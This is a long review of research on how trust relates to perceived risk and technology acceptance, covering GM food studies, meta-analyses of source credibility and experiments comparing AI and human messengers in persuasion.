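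### How much does trust explain?

Sjöberg argues that researchers give trust too much importance, because in most studies it explains only about 10% of the variance in perceived risk (the differences between people's ratings). This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.32. Such a result is usually statistically significant, but only because surveys have large samples, and significance does not measure how important an effect is. In the replication by Pauer and colleagues, the correlation between people's average trust and their average perceived risk was −0.22, which explains about 5% of the variance.

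Other explanations of perceived risk also leave most of its variation unexplained. According to Sjöberg, the best-known one, based on how new a hazard is and how much people dread it, explains about 20% of the variance between individuals. Trust is therefore one of several modest influences. Sjöberg also cites a study by Viklund in four European countries, where general trust in other people predicted perceived risk better than trust in those who managed the particular hazard, a result that is hard to explain if people judge a reactor by its operators.

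Sjöberg also argues that people can trust the experts and still reject the technology. Drottz-Sjöberg interviewed residents of two small Swedish communities that had voted against further studies for a nuclear waste repository. Some did not distrust the industry, the experts or the authorities, but still did not want the repository. *The Effects of Epistemic Trust and Social Trust on Public Acceptance*, a Chinese study of genetically modified food, reports Sjöberg's explanation that people doubt whether science has discovered all the harmful effects. Sjöberg calls trust in the underlying science "epistemic trust". A resident might consider the waste company's geologists honest and highly skilled, but doubt that anyone can predict what will happen to a buried canister over 100,000 years.

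*Too much trust in (social) trust* tested this with 2005 data from two Swedish municipalities that investigators were then assessing as sites for a spent nuclear fuel repository. Social trust mattered less to perceived risk than either epistemic trust or perceived antagonism, the belief that the parties have opposing interests and goals. The results were similar for residents' attitudes to the repository and for how they intended to vote.

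If Sjöberg is right, a more trusted messenger will not reassure people who doubt that anyone could know all of a technology's effects. They would need better evidence or a plan for dealing with surprises. But Sjöberg's measure may have a weakness like the one Sjöberg found in Siegrist's. Saying that a technology has unknown harmful effects is close to saying that it is risky, so a strong correlation between the two answers may partly reflect their similar meaning.

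In the 2021 review, Siegrist responded to doubts about trust by arguing that its importance varies by hazard and group, and that researchers should also ask which form of trust people rely on in a given situation. This is a reasonable answer to a figure like 10%, because an average can hide large differences. If trust had a correlation of −0.4 with perceived risk for half of all hazards and 0.2 for the other half, the average correlation would be −0.1. Trust would then seem to explain only 1% of the variance, although it would explain 16% for the first half and 4% for the second.

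Trust is linked to lower perceived risk for some hazards and higher perceived risk for others. *Communicating Risk in the Age of Misinformation*, a review of risk communication research, found that trust generally goes with lower perceived risk and greater acceptance of technologies, including AI. But *The influence of disaster knowledge, official trust, and sources of warning information*, a survey in typhoon-prone parts of China, found that people with more trust in officials saw more risk from typhoons. The researchers surveyed people within six months of a typhoon that almost all of them had experienced. As with avian influenza in Taiwan, people may have seen more risk because those they trusted had warned them.

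Siegrist's reply is hard to test, though, unless someone can predict where trust will matter. The knowledge hypothesis offered a simple rule for predicting this, but the replication has removed much of its support. Siegrist's review also called for a better understanding of what determines which mental shortcuts people use to evaluate hazards.

### Why people trust science they do not understand

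Many people trust science although they know little about it. *A cognitive perspective on trust in science* (Pfänder, 2025) cites a survey of 68 countries in which trust in scientists averaged 3.62 on a five-point scale and no country fell below the midpoint. Countries whose pupils did better on international science tests did not trust scientists significantly more. In the United States, where confidence in scientists is also fairly high, only half of adults could identify a scientific hypothesis in a 2020 survey.

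Pfänder argues that trust without knowledge can be rational. People are impressed when someone discovers something hard to know, such as the size of the Milky Way, and they infer that the discoverer is competent. They can keep this impression after forgetting the discovery. In Pfänder's experiments, reading about impressive findings increased people's trust in science, even though they forgot much of the content almost immediately.

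People who know little about a technology also infer competence from agreement. Suppose two laboratories each know the right answer half the time and otherwise pick at random from ten possible answers. One laboratory alone would be right 55% of the time. If both gave the same answer, that answer would be right 93% of the time, because two guessers seldom make the same mistake. The inference fails if the laboratories copied each other or the same sponsor paid both to give that answer. In Pfänder's experiments, people who had no relevant knowledge treated agreement as a sign of accuracy and competence, but less so when they had reason to think the sources were biased.

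In a representative survey in France, people trusted a science more if they considered it precise and thought its scientists agreed, which fits this account. Pfänder also found that almost everyone in American samples accepted most basic scientific facts, including people who said they did not trust science and people who believed that the earth is flat. Pfänder infers that people who reject science usually reject particular claims, for reasons outside science.

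This account explains trust in scientists' competence better than trust in their motives. In the 68-country survey, 78% of people thought scientists were qualified to do high-impact research, but only 57% thought most scientists were honest and 56% thought most were concerned about people's well-being. People who trust scientists in general also don't always trust them about a disputed technology. In 2014, 88% of surveyed scientists connected to the American Association for the Advancement of Science considered genetically modified food safe to eat, compared with 37% of the American public. Many people may not have known how widely scientists agreed, or may have suspected that industry had influenced the scientists.

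### When a false claim cites scientists

People who trust science without being able to check it may also trust an imitation of it. O'Brien, Palmer and Albarracin (2021), in *Misplaced trust*, gave Americans articles containing false claims. In two experiments, the claim was that the government had created the "Valza Virus", which is fictional, in a laboratory and covered this up. In a third, it was that genetically modified food causes tumours. Each participant read either a version that cited scientists and their studies or one that relied on activists. Participants then rated their belief in the article from 1 to 5 and answered questions about their trust in science.

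The table shows estimated belief for people one standard deviation above and below the average in trust.

| Article and participants | High trust, scientists cited | High trust, activists cited | Low trust, scientists cited | Low trust, activists cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virus, online workers | 3.77 | 2.90 | 3.82 | 3.90 |
| Virus, national sample | 3.48 | 2.83 | 3.55 | 3.32 |
| Modified food, online workers | 3.59 | 2.98 | 3.96 | 3.77 |

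Across the three experiments, citing scientists increased belief in the false claims by about half a standard deviation among people with high trust and hardly at all (0.06) among those with low trust. But people with high trust never believed the claims more than people with low trust did. They were much more sceptical of the activists, and citing scientists removed most or all of that difference. In remarks quoted by The Journalist's Resource, O'Brien and colleagues reject the conclusion that trusting science is risky and warn only against applying that trust too broadly.

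O'Brien and colleagues randomly assigned the references, so their experiments show that references can increase belief. However, the researchers only measured trust, and did so after participants had read about a supposed cover-up, so the experiments do not show that trust itself makes people vulnerable. Some participants may also have agreed with whatever they read. Because five of the eight trust questions were statements critical of science, these participants would appear to have low trust in science and a strong belief in the article.

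A fourth experiment aimed to change how people approached the article on modified food. Some participants first named three examples of science benefiting humanity, which did not significantly change their belief compared with a control group. Others named three examples of people needing to think for themselves, and their belief averaged 3.23, against 3.54 in the control group. The drop was about the same whether or not the article cited scientists. However, all the articles in these experiments were false, so the exercise may have made people doubt everything, including true claims.

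People who understood research methods better generally believed the false articles less. But in the third experiment, scientific references increased their belief more than that of people who understood methods poorly. The effect came from an article about a real study of tumours in laboratory animals that a peer-reviewed journal had published and later retracted. Readers who knew what good evidence usually looks like could recognise a published experiment, but the article omitted the retraction.

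In a release from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, the researchers recommend paying attention to whether several scientists agree. Agreement is also the cue in Pfänder's account, but a dishonest writer can fake it. The false article about the virus, for example, cited scientists at several prominent universities.

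## Does trust lead to acceptance of a technology, or follow from it?

Trust and acceptance tend to go together. Rousselière and Rousselière (2009) point out in *On the Impact of Trust on Consumer Willingness to Purchase GM Food* that researchers have usually assumed trust comes first. On this causal view, people who trust a food regulator see less risk in the foods it approves, so they are more willing to eat them. The TCC model also runs from trust to cooperation. On the associationist view, trust and acceptance could both follow from an existing attitude to the technology. A shopper who dislikes the idea of moving genes between species may, because of that dislike, think genetically modified (GM) food is dangerous, refuse to buy it and distrust the ministry that approved it.

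Whether trust causes acceptance matters to anyone who hopes to win acceptance by earning trust. If it does, people should be more willing to accept what a regulator approves once they trust the regulator more. But if people's prior attitude to a technology produces both their trust and their acceptance, a better-liked spokesperson will change few minds about the technology and may lose the public's trust by defending it.

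### How one feeling could produce all the answers

The usual explanation for the associationist view is the affect heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge something by how good or bad it feels. A shopper asked how risky GM food is may have no evidence and answer from a feeling about it instead. The same feeling can guide the shopper's answers about how useful the food is, whether shops should sell it and whether its regulator is honest. The answers will then be consistent with one another, even though none of them is a reason for any other.

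Eiser (2004), in *Public Perception of Risk*, notes that such associations can become so automatic that people don't know where they came from. Eiser also describes how a feeling about a technology could spread to the people who talk about it. People tend to believe those they like, and to like those who agree with them. An opponent of GM food may therefore come to like its critics, listen to them more and become more opposed. Trust is then both a cause and an effect of the person's attitude to the technology. Experience may not change that attitude, because people who avoid a product never find out whether it would have harmed them.

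Scholderer (2004), in *Consumer Attitudes towards Genetically Modified Foods in Europe*, used survey answers from four countries to compare two explanations of how people judge GM food. Earlier researchers had assumed that people weigh its risks against its benefits to reach an overall opinion. The alternative is that people start with an overall opinion and express it when they rate the risks and benefits. The alternative fitted the data better, which suggests that a single opinion underlies the answers, but a good fit does not show which opinion people formed first.

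Scholderer interprets people's views of GM food as expressing wider attitudes to nature, technology and the institutions that control food production. Under this interpretation, trust could still be a cause, because general distrust of the food system could shape someone's attitude to GM food, and that attitude could then shape their trust in a particular agency.

### A test with three correlations

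Rousselière and Rousselière cite Eiser, Miles and Frewer's *Trust, perceived risk and attitudes toward food technologies* (2002) and Poortinga and Pidgeon's *Trust in Risk Regulation* (2005) for the contrast between the two views. Poortinga and Pidgeon compared the views using three British datasets on GM food. They concluded that trust in regulation expresses how acceptable people find GM food rather than determining it. Affect accounted for much of what trust, perceived risk, perceived benefit and acceptability had in common.

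Poortinga and Pidgeon used partial correlations, which measure how closely two things are linked among people who are alike on a third. Let T stand for trust, R for perceived risk and A for acceptance, and let *r*(TR) be the ordinary correlation between trust and perceived risk. The partial correlation between trust and risk, with acceptance held constant, is:

[*r*(TR) − *r*(TA) × *r*(RA)] ÷ √[(1 − *r*(TA)²) × (1 − *r*(RA)²)]

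The following figures are invented. Trust correlates at −0.4 with perceived risk and at 0.6 with acceptance, and perceived risk correlates at −0.6 with acceptance.

If trust increases acceptance only by lowering perceived risk, people who see the same risk should be equally accepting, however much they trust the regulator. Holding risk constant should then remove the link between trust and acceptance. With these figures, most of the link remains:

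(0.6 − 0.24) ÷ √(0.84 × 0.64) = 0.49

If a general attitude produces all three answers, and acceptance is a good measure of that attitude, then trust and perceived risk should be unrelated among people who are equally accepting. Holding acceptance constant does remove almost all of that link:

(−0.4 + 0.36) ÷ √(0.64 × 0.64) = −0.06

These results fit the associationist view and conflict with a simple chain from trust to risk to acceptance. But they cannot prove whether trust leads to acceptance or follows from it. Trusting a regulator might lead people to accept a technology and then persuade themselves that it is safe. Trust would then come first, but trust and risk would still be unrelated once acceptance was held constant. The results are also consistent with the TCC model, because it allows trust to affect cooperation directly.

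Poor measurement could also make a true causal chain fail the test. If people's answers about risk don't accurately reflect how they see the risk, holding the answers constant does not hold their perceptions constant. However, explaining the invented figures this way would require two unlikely conditions: that only 40% of the variation in the answers reflects real differences in perceived risk, and that perceived risk determines acceptance almost completely.

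According to Rousselière and Rousselière, Poortinga and Pidgeon could not completely rule out the causal chain. One of their data sets covered 296 people. In a sample that size, a partial correlation of −0.06 has a margin of error of about ±0.11, so a weak link between trust and risk could easily remain.

### Surveys in Italy, Germany and elsewhere

Boecker and Nocella (2006), in *A Critical Account of the Relationship between Institutional Trust, Risk Perception*, also found support for the associationist view in consumer surveys in Italy and Germany. They object to the causal chain on conceptual grounds, arguing that trust matters only when something could go wrong, so people must see a risk before trust can affect their decision. This is a good argument against putting trust before any awareness of risk, but it does not rule out a more modest causal view, in which people first notice that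 a food might be harmful and then rely on their trust in the regulator to judge how harmful it is.

Other German results fit neither view well. If trust merely expressed an attitude to GM food, the two should be closely related. But Boecker and Nocella's *Trust in authorities monitoring the distribution of genetically modified foods* found that measures of trust correlated only moderately, on average, with the other factors it examined. Boecker's *Perceived Risk is Important for Consumers' Acceptance of Genetically Modified Foods* (2006) studied 24 people who rejected GM food and 36 who accepted it. In both groups, perceived risk mattered much more than trust to whether people intended to buy the food, and trust and perceived risk were only weakly linked. This counts against both the causal chain, which depends on that link, and the associationist view, which predicts it. But with only 60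 people, the study is weak evidence against either.

Rousselière and Rousselière analysed answers from 12,320 people in a European Union survey in late 2005. They jointly modelled trust in five kinds of source and willingness to buy GM food for at least one reason, such as better health or a lower price. After they allowed for age, knowledge, politics, country and other differences, willingness to buy was still correlated with trust in scientists (0.22), public authorities (0.19) and industry (0.16). They suggest that a more general attitude to biotechnology may influence both trust and willingness to buy.

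But willingness to buy had almost no correlation with trust in environmental groups (−0.02). If people simply trusted whoever shared their opinion of GM food, its opponents should have trusted these groups more than its supporters did. Some people may be more trusting in general, which could have hidden such a preference among opponents. People who trusted industry also tended to trust environmental groups (correlation 0.25).

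Kelley's *Beware of feedback effects among trust, risk and public opinion* uses five national surveys in Australia to argue that trust and acceptance influence each other. Trust in scientific authorities makes people more willing to support genetic modification in agriculture, but emotional reactions to the technology also affect trust and perceived risk. An ordinary regression that predicts support from trust therefore gives a biased estimate, because it counts both influences as the effect of trust.

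### An experiment with beer and yoghurt

Frewer, Scholderer and Bredahl (2003), in *Communicating about the Risks and Benefits of Genetically Modified Foods*, tested the two views in an experiment with 1,405 shoppers in Denmark, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom. Scholderer's 2004 dissertation describes the procedure in detail. In June and July 1999, interviewers stopped people in shopping malls and asked them three questions about their attitudes to gene technology in food production. Anyone who gave it the lowest possible rating on all three could not take part, so the experiment left out the technology's strongest opponents.

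Each participant saw four beers or four yoghurts, one of which was labelled as genetically modified (GM). The GM beer was cheap, and its modified yeast saved energy in brewing. The GM yoghurt was fat-free and smooth without artificial additives. None of the products was real GM food, and nobody tasted them.

Most participants also received either a four-page brochure with the main arguments for and against GM food or a one-page leaflet about the GM product in front of them. The researchers randomly attributed each text to the European Association of Industry, the European Association of Consumers or the European Commission. They had invented both associations. A control group of about 200 people read nothing.

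The two kinds of text came from workshops in 1997, where 48 European food biotechnology experts from companies, authorities, consumer organisations and other groups discussed how to communicate about GM food. Most favoured giving people more information, because they thought negative attitudes came from a lack of it. The experiment gave little support to this view, which is known as the deficit model.

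After reading, participants ranked the four products and rated the risks and benefits of GM food. Those who had read a text also answered ten questions about its source, including how knowledgeable the source was and whether it was likely to withhold information.

The information had little effect on people's attitudes to GM food, and it hardly mattered whether they read the brochure or the leaflet. Their opinions of the source also contributed very little to any change in attitude. About 400 people read a text attributed to each source. A simple comparison of two groups that size has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, so the named source is unlikely to have had a large effect.

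Participants who started with a better opinion of gene technology rated the source more highly, even after the researchers controlled for which source it was. According to Scholderer, prior attitudes explained 7% of the variance in ratings of the source's expertise and 10% in ratings of its trustworthiness, almost twice as much as the source's identity explained. Frewer and colleagues concluded that people's attitudes had shaped their view of the source's motives, and that trust had not shaped how they saw the risk.

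Figures of 7% and 10% leave at least 90% of the variance in trust unexplained. Sjöberg had called trust overrated because it explains about 10% of the variance in perceived risk, and the same objection applies to using attitude to gene technology to explain trust. That attitude may be one influence on trust, but trust is clearly more than an expression of it.

The experiment also provides weaker evidence about cause than its random assignment might suggest, because the researchers randomly assigned the source but not participants' attitudes. A shopper may have disliked gene technology in 1999 because of years of distrust in food authorities. That distrust would have shaped the shopper's attitude long before the interview, and the attitude would then have affected trust in the leaflet's source.

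Scholderer warns that a consumer organisation could lose credibility by promoting the benefits of GM food. The experiment cannot show such a loss, because the researchers measured trust only after people had read the text. Supporters of gene technology may have trusted the European Commission more even before they read it.

The lack of attitude change also does not show that trust never matters. Hardly any of the texts persuaded people, whoever had signed them, so the experiment reveals little about how much a trusted source could add to a better argument. Another report on the experiment, also titled *Communicating about the risks and benefits of genetically modified foods*, limits its conclusions to countries where people already have established attitudes to GM food.

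That report also found that trust was related to product choice. Participants who had read the leaflet were more likely to choose the GM product if they thought the source was honest, as the causal view predicts. The associationist view can also explain this result, since people who liked GM food may have both chosen it and rated the source as honest. Among participants who had read the balanced brochure, however, those who thought the source was *dishonest* were more likely to choose the GM product, which neither view easily explains.

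### Learning the position before the qualifications

In *Should We Retire the Concept of Source Credibility?*, Andrews, Walter and Atad (2025) studied how people judge a source. Some participants learned the source's position on a scientific topic before its qualifications, and others learned the qualifications first. One experiment used an expert source (474 participants), and the other used a non-expert source (411 participants).

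The order in which people learn a source's qualifications and position could matter a great deal. Suppose a reader who wants a pesticide banned first learns that a toxicologist has twenty years' experience. The reader has to judge her expertise without knowing whether they agree. A reader who already knows that she supports the pesticide may be less impressed by her experience, or may wonder who funded her work. On the associationist view, agreement should therefore affect a source's credibility more when people learn the position first. On the causal view, good qualifications should persuade people more when they come first, because readers can then use them to judge what the source says.

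Every participant in this design ends up with the same facts about the same source, so a difference between the groups must come from the order in which they learned them. Comparing two sources such as Oppenheimer and *Pravda* is less clear, because they differ in many ways. Andrews and colleagues conclude that their findings complicate the idea that credible sources can communicate effectively about value-laden topics. But even a strong effect of order would not show which of the two views is right, because people could judge a source by its position and still learn something from sources they trust.

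### An experiment to separate the two views

In the 2021 review, Siegrist called for experiments on whether trust influences people's attitudes to a technology or results from them. Such an experiment would have to change people's trust and their feelings about the technology separately, and see whether changing one changes the other.

For example, researchers could choose a new food additive that few people have an opinion about. They would first ask participants how much they trust the food regulator, how risky they think the additive is and whether they would accept it. Half the participants, chosen at random, would then read that the regulator had published an embarrassing report on its own officials' links with drug companies. Half, chosen in a separate random draw, would try a pleasant drink containing the additive, so some people would get both treatments and some neither. Everyone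 would answer the same questions again a few weeks later.

| Treatment | If trust leads to acceptance | If an attitude to the additive produces both |
|---|---|---|
| Reading about the regulator's honesty | Perceived risk falls and acceptance rises | Perceived risk and acceptance stay the same |
| Enjoying the drink | Trust in the regulator stays the same | Trust and acceptance rise, and perceived risk falls |

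If both treatments worked, trust and acceptance would each influence the other, as in Eiser's loop. The report would have to be about something other than additives, since news that the regulator tests additives carefully is also evidence that they are safe. The researchers would also need to check that reading the report had increased trust. If it had not, a lack of change in acceptance would not show whether trust affects acceptance.

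Scholderer has already used tasting in an experiment with 746 people in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden. Participants tasted cheese, some of them after seeing a label that said its starter culture was genetically modified, and then answered questions about GM food. A similar experiment that also asked about trust in food regulators would test whether trust follows from attitudes.

With about 800 participants, the additive experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations from either treatment. Researchers could then repeat the experiment with GM food, about which many people formed opinions long ago, to see whether trust matters mainly while opinions are still forming.

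## How much do minds change when only the messenger changes?

The simplest way to measure a messenger's effect is to give two groups the same text under different names. *Effects of Source Credibility in the Presence or Absence of Prior Attitudes* (Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel, 2010) pooled 53 data sets of this kind, covering 4,502 people. Each experiment compared a credible source with a less credible one and measured opinions at least twice after the message, on average about two weeks apart. At the first measurement, people who got the message from the credible source agreed with it more by 0.35 standard deviations. By the second, the difference had fallen to 0.21.

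With a difference of 0.35 standard deviations, a randomly chosen person from the credible source's audience would agree with the message more than a randomly chosen person from the other audience about 60% of the time. If the less credible source persuaded half its audience to accept a pesticide, the credible one would persuade about 64%. A shift that large could easily decide a local vote on a waste site, even though the source accounts for only about 3% of the variance in people's opinions.

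The estimate depends a little on the averaging method. One that allows for the large variation between experiments gives 0.42 at first and 0.23 later. Kumkale and colleagues left out experiments in which participants had not noticed any difference in credibility. Their figures therefore apply to differences that audiences noticed, and an agency that replaces one spokesperson with a slightly more trusted one should expect a smaller effect.

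The effect of changing the source varied widely among the four articles in Hovland and Weiss's 1951 experiment. On the same standardised scale, the effect straight after reading was 0.83 for the article on atomic submarines, which was attributed to either Oppenheimer or *Pravda*, 0.38 for the one on antihistamines, and 0.03 for the one on the future of cinemas.

### People who have no opinion yet

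Much of the variation depended on whether people already had an opinion. Kumkale and colleagues sorted the experiments by topic, assuming that people had existing attitudes to subjects such as capital punishment but not to a fictitious product or a dispute between two unfamiliar countries. They also estimated how much participants were likely to know.

| Audience | Effect of the source at first | Effect later |
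|---|---|---|
| No prior attitude, low or moderate knowledge | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| No prior attitude, high knowledge | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Prior attitude, low or moderate knowledge | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Prior attitude, high knowledge | 0.24 | 0.16 |

An effect of 0.75 is large. If the less credible source persuaded half of such an audience, the credible one would persuade about 77%. Among people who already had an attitude, the effect was less than half that size, and the difference between 0.33 and 0.24 could easily be due to chance.

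Kumkale and colleagues attribute the pattern to what people can rely on besides the source. Someone with an opinion about nuclear power can recall it immediately and will usually trust it more than a stranger's job title. Someone with no opinion but plenty of relevant knowledge can use that knowledge to form one. A person with neither has only the message and its source, and may not absorb the message in a single hearing. Among people without a prior attitude, the source's effect was 0.78 when they received the message once and 0.53 when they received it more than once, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

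This helps explain why the name on a leaflet about genetically modified food hardly mattered to the European shoppers studied by Frewer and colleagues, many of whom already had a view. The messenger should have more influence when the hazard is new. One of the pooled experiments, from 1968, was about problems with the use of X-rays, and Kumkale and colleagues thought participants had no settled attitude on that topic. The source's effect was 0.78, but with only 72 participants, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.2.

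The dual-process theories also predict that the source matters less when an issue affects people personally, but the pooled data don't show this. Among people with prior attitudes, the effect was 0.33 when the topic had important consequences for them and 0.31 when it did not.

These comparisons are weaker evidence than the experiments themselves, because researchers randomly assigned the source within each experiment but did not randomly assign topics to experiments. Experiments on fictitious products may differ from experiments on capital punishment in other ways, such as how strongly the chosen sources contrasted.

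### Why the advantage fades

The source's effect shrank most among people with no prior attitude and little knowledge, the group in which it had been largest, falling from 0.75 to 0.35. Kumkale and colleagues argue that these people had used the source as a shortcut ("she's an expert, so it's probably true") and had not thought much about the arguments, so they had little to support their opinion once the expert was no longer in mind.

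Persuasion by the arguments lasted better. About a quarter of the data sets included a group that received the message with no source named. Agreement in these groups fell by 0.07 standard deviations between the two measurements, which could be due to chance.

A 1953 experiment by Kelman and Hovland, also in the pooled data, suggests that the source's influence can return when people are reminded who spoke. The source's effect was 0.35 at first. Three weeks later, it was 0.02 among people who got no reminder and 0.75 among those who got one. This fits Hovland and Weiss's account of the sleeper effect.

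A messenger's influence therefore depends partly on how soon people decide after reading the message. A parent who reads a health agency's leaflet in a clinic and has to decide about a vaccine ten minutes later still has the agency in mind. A voter who reads the same agency's report a month before a referendum may remember some of its claims but not where they came from. Printing the agency's name on the ballot paper would probably restore some of its influence.

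### Changing the text as well as the name

Kumkale and colleagues could not compare the effects of the source and the strength of the arguments, because the experiments rarely varied the arguments. McCroskey's 1966 dissertation came closest, presenting messages on capital punishment and federal control of education, with or without supporting evidence, from more and less credible sources. In the results that Kumkale and colleagues list, the source's effect averaged 0.21 when the message included evidence and 0.35 when it did not. Four to seven weeks later, the averages were 0.04 and 0.30. This suggests that evidence makes an audience less dependent on the speaker, but the initial difference came entirely from the education topic.

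In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) varied the text and the messenger together in an experiment with 2,142 Americans. Some read that AI could reduce energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by 40% if combined with efficiency policies and low-carbon power. Others read that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity a year as Ireland. Each text cited either scientific work or a news article, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive).

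| Text | Scientist | News article |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| Negative | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The figures are differences from the control group, whose average was 8.5. Changing the text from negative to positive moved belief by about 50 points, while changing the messenger moved it by at most about 2. The paper's standard errors imply a standard deviation of roughly 57 points for individual answers. By that estimate, the text made a difference of nearly 0.9 standard deviations and the messenger about 0.04 or less.

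Of the many other outcomes, the messenger significantly affected only the preference for a fridge with AI features, and with so many comparisons, this result could easily be due to chance. The text also affected policy views, though less than beliefs. The positive text raised support for subsidising AI-enabled heating and cooling by 15 points, and the negative text raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by 5 points.

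The contrast between 50 points and 2 is easy to overinterpret, because neither messenger was distrusted by most people. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants' average trust was about 74 for scientists and 47 for the news media, and people may trust a news report of a calculation because they trust whoever did the calculation. Comparing an AI company with an environmental campaign group might have produced a larger difference.

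The texts, by contrast, were about as different as they could be, since one described AI as saving energy and the other as wasting it. Readers of the first will naturally think better of AI's environmental effects than readers of the second. This difference shows that people took in what they read, but not that they judged the quality of the evidence.

Brodeur and colleagues present their result as consistent with an earlier experiment on home heating. Hafner, Elmes and Read (2017), in *Exploring the Role of Messenger Effects and Feedback Frames*, told 493 people about either the financial or the environmental benefits of choosing an energy-efficient heat pump over a standard boiler. The information came from a neighbour, the government, industry, a utility company or nobody in particular. People then rated how likely they were to choose the heat pump. According to Brodeur and colleagues,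 the messenger did not matter, but the type of benefit described had a substantial effect.

However, the heating experiment had five messenger conditions, with only about 100 people in each. A comparison between two groups of that size would miss a true effect of 0.35 about three times in ten, and an effect of 0.2 about seven times in ten. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a very large messenger effect but weak evidence against an ordinary one.

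Studies of corrections have a related problem, because a correction introduces a new text and a new source at the same time. Ye and Zhang (2025), in *Meta-Analysis Based on Source Credibility Theory*, pooled 13 studies of health misinformation on social media, with 8,134 people. Corrections from organisations lowered belief in the misinformation by 0.33 standard deviations compared with no correction. Corrections from organisations and other social media users, taken together, raised belief in the facts by 0.85. The 0.33 measures the effect of receiving a correction at all, so it is not equivalent to the similar figure of 0.35 from the persuasion experiments. Measuring what the organisation's name added would require comparing its correction with the same correction from someone else. Ye and Zhang did compare the two kinds of source on negative emotions towards the correction and found a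 difference of 0.31, so a messenger can affect how annoyed people are by a correction, whether or not it affects how far they believe it.

### The same argument from a person or an AI system

AI systems have made it easier to hold an argument constant while changing the messenger, since researchers can have a model write or deliver it and tell some people that a human did. According to *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, Huang and Wang pooled 121 experiments with 53,977 people and found that AI and human communicators changed attitudes and behaviour equally well, but that AI was less effective at changing people's intentions.

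In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) asked 955 people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed or, if they had none, another belief that most experts would reject. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, then argued against the belief in a short conversation, using facts and evidence. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an "expert". Confidence fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and 5 points for the other beliefs, and the description made no significant difference.

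Not everyone in the "expert" group believed the description. In their comments, 45% clearly treated the other party as human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result.

For *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message supporting one of four policies, such as paying college athletes or importing drugs. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about its author. Among those given an author, 92% believed the label. The messages raised support by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. Support rose by 1.0 point less with the AI label than with the human one, with a margin of error from 2.9 points less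 to 0.8 points more.

Gallegos and colleagues chose little-discussed policies on which people would have weak opinions. The pooled experiments found the largest source effects under these conditions, yet the label had almost no effect here. One likely reason is that both labels included the word "expert", so they differed little in credibility. Another is that the messages relied on evidence and logic, which readers could consider without knowing who had written them.

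In a more recent experiment, *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) had people with negative views of COVID-19 vaccines describe a conspiracy theory they believed about the disease and discuss it with a language model. The researchers presented the model as either an AI or a person (a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker). Confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points under the AI label and 13 under the human label, a clear difference of 0.30 standard deviations, close to the average in the pooled experiments.

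None of the three human roles implies medical expertise, so expertise is unlikely to explain the result. Participants rated the supposed person as more neutral than the AI, and this statistically accounted for much of the difference. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people are warier of AI when the topic is their own health, and that opinions of chatbots had worsened since Boissin and colleagues ran their experiment.

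The researchers' exclusions may also explain part of the result. They excluded 87 people from the human-label group, roughly a third of it, for doubting that they had talked to a human, and had no reason to exclude similar people from the AI group. The people left in the human-label group may therefore have been more trusting and so easier to persuade. If the 87 had changed as much as people in the AI group did, the average fall under the human label would have been about 11 points instead of 13. If they had not changed at all, it would have been under 9, and most of the difference between the labels would have disappeared.

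In all these experiments, the source was at least acceptable to most participants. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) deliberately damaged the source's credibility. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held a misconception about economics, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves, and had ChatGPT argue against it. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. The strongest version of this warning also showed a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

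Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4, or about 0.84 standard deviations. After the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less, a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations. The warning did more to prevent complete changes of mind. Among people who had held the misconception strongly, 34% reversed their view without a warning and 22% did so after the strongest one. People who had read that warning wrote more in the conversation and argued back more, so distrust seems to have made them resist the arguments rather than ignore them.

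The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of the arguments. DiGiuseppe and Robison measured the 1.20-point change by asking the same people twice, and people chosen for holding an extreme view tend to give a milder answer the second time, whatever happens in between. They measured the effect of the warning by comparing randomly assigned groups, which avoids that problem.

### When the source should matter most

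The source should matter most when the possible speakers differ in credibility as sharply as Oppenheimer and *Pravda* did. Party leaders can also provide a sharp contrast, because the same politician may be highly credible to half the audience and untrustworthy to the other half.

The source also matters more when readers have little else to judge. *Labeling AI-generated media online* describes two experiments in which labels on social media posts containing AI-generated images lowered belief in the posts' main claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. The labels discredited most of the evidence as well as the source, because a photograph supports a claim only if a camera took it, whereas a policy argument can be sound whoever wrote it. Headlines also give readers little to examine, and *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* reports that readers doubted headlines with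 this label even when they were true or written by humans. In studies by Ji and Zhang, described in the review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, an "AI-written" label made a message less persuasive, but strong arguments partly made up for it.

People seem to judge a message by both its content and its source. Ou and Ho (2024), in *Factors Associated with Information Credibility Perceptions*, pooled 85 studies of what makes information believable. Believability correlated at 0.47 with the quality of the arguments and at 0.42 with the credibility of the source, so neither link was clearly stronger. For health topics, the correlation with source credibility was 0.64, but only three studies measured it. Both links were weaker in experiments than in surveys, where people who like a conclusion may rate everything about the message highly.

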